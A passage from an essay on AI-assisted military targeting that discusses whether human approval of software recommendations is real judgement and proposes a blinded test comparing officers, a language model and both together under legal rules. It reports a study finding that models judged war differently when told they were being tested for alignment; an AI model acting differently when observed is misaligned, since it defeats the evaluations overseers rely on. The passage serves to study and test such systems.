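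The second reviewer rejects 200 proposals, more than twice as many as the third, but does nothing to improve the list. A high rejection rate is therefore not evidence of careful review. An army has to know whether its reviewers reject wrong proposals more often than correct ones, and it can find out by inserting proposals it knows to be wrong. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays.

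Checking the software's answers works for facts but less well for value judgements, because the army has no settled answers to compare them with. Officers could accept poor answers about excessive harm for years without having any reason to trust the software less.

### When an approval is a person's own judgement

A commander who relies on software to count the people in the farmhouse cellar can still decide whether to bomb the farmhouse. But if the software also reports that the harm to civilians would not be excessive, and the commander accepts this as another factual finding, nobody in the headquarters has weighed the harm to the four villagers against the military advantage of destroying the mortar.

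One way to tell whether a commander exercised judgement or just approved whatever appeared on the screen is to ask whether they would have refused the strike if there had been forty villagers in the cellar and the software had still recommended it. The commander also needs enough time to notice the number of villagers, and must be free to refuse without being punished for slowing the operation down. In September 2026, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to check its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

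A harder case is the commander who reads the reasons the software gives and finds them convincing. People often adopt other people's reasons, including their lawyers', and we don't usually say they have stopped thinking. But good reasons for the wrong answer can also convince a tired officer. An army could have the commander write down a provisional answer before seeing the software's. This takes time, but it would show how often the software changes people's minds, and whether it does so more often when its answer is right.

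Longreads' extract says the army gave officers "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists. If that is accurate, whoever gave the approval was judging every resulting attack in advance, without reviewing individual targets. Given Lavender's error rate of 10 per cent, that approval could not meet the standard the ICRC sets for activating an autonomous weapon.

### A test that could separate the positions

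A more informative test would use perhaps 200 new cases covering all four rules. Military lawyers would write the cases and keep them offline until the test, so that no model could have been trained on them. Li and colleagues screened their historical cases for material that models had memorised, but their statistical check worked only on models whose inner workings are open to inspection.

Four groups would answer the same cases in the same time:

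- officers with a legal adviser but no AI;
- a language model alone;
- officers who see the model's recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong;
- officers who know only the general situation and set limits in advance, which a simple program then applies.

A panel of experienced commanders and military lawyers would mark each answer as acceptable or not, without knowing which group it came from. Staff would first rewrite all the answers in one format, because language models have a recognisable style. Panel members would also answer every case themselves before seeing anyone else's answer, which would show how much they disagree with one another.

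A model's disagreement with experts has to be compared with their disagreement with one another, but a model can pass this test too easily. Suppose six of ten experts think a strike would be excessive and four do not. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 24 (53 per cent) disagree. A model that sides with the majority disagrees with only four of the ten experts (40 per cent). It therefore appears to agree with the experts more often than they agree with one another, although it may only have learned to predict the most popular answer.

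Changing the facts makes this harder to fake. Each case would appear in several versions, some with a change that matters legally and some with a change that does not. For the four rules, the changes might look like this:

| Rule | Change that should affect the answer | Change that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about civilian status | A neighbour says the man has been repairing drains all week | The report calls him "the suspect" instead of "the man" |
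| Excessive civilian harm | Ten more villagers go down to the cellar | The villagers have foreign names |
| Perfidy | A decoy vehicle displays a red cross | The order describes the plan as a "clever ruse" |
| Destruction of property | A nearby hill turns out to offer the same view of the road | The owner supports the enemy |

A relevant change need not reverse the answer. Ten more villagers may not change it if the strike was already unlawful, but they should never make the strike more acceptable. Testers would run each version many times because the model's answers vary. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* shows how to do this with another irrelevant change, the language of the question. Its experiment ran nine models on the same nuclear scenarios in four languages, 30 times for each combination.

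Testers should also give the model no sign that it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models in its experiment became less willing to start a war when the question was described as a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts on human values. For nine of them, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. A model that passes a legal test might therefore behave differently in a headquarters, so testers should make the cases look like ordinary staff work. They should do the same when testing officers, who may also behave better under observation.

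If the panel found the model's answers as acceptable as the officers', and the model responded at least as reliably to relevant changes in the facts, it would be hard to maintain that only people can apply these standards well. If the model followed the majority in ordinary cases but failed when the facts changed, that would support the critics who say it only matches patterns. Officers using AI might do better than the model or officers working alone, or they might repeat the deliberate mistakes in the model's answers.

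The officers in the fourth group, who set limits in advance, would later see the individual cases and say whether they would still allow each strike. The share they would now stop would measure how far judgement in advance falls short of judgement on the spot. The shortfall is probably very small for warships at sea and considerable for trucks near a town.
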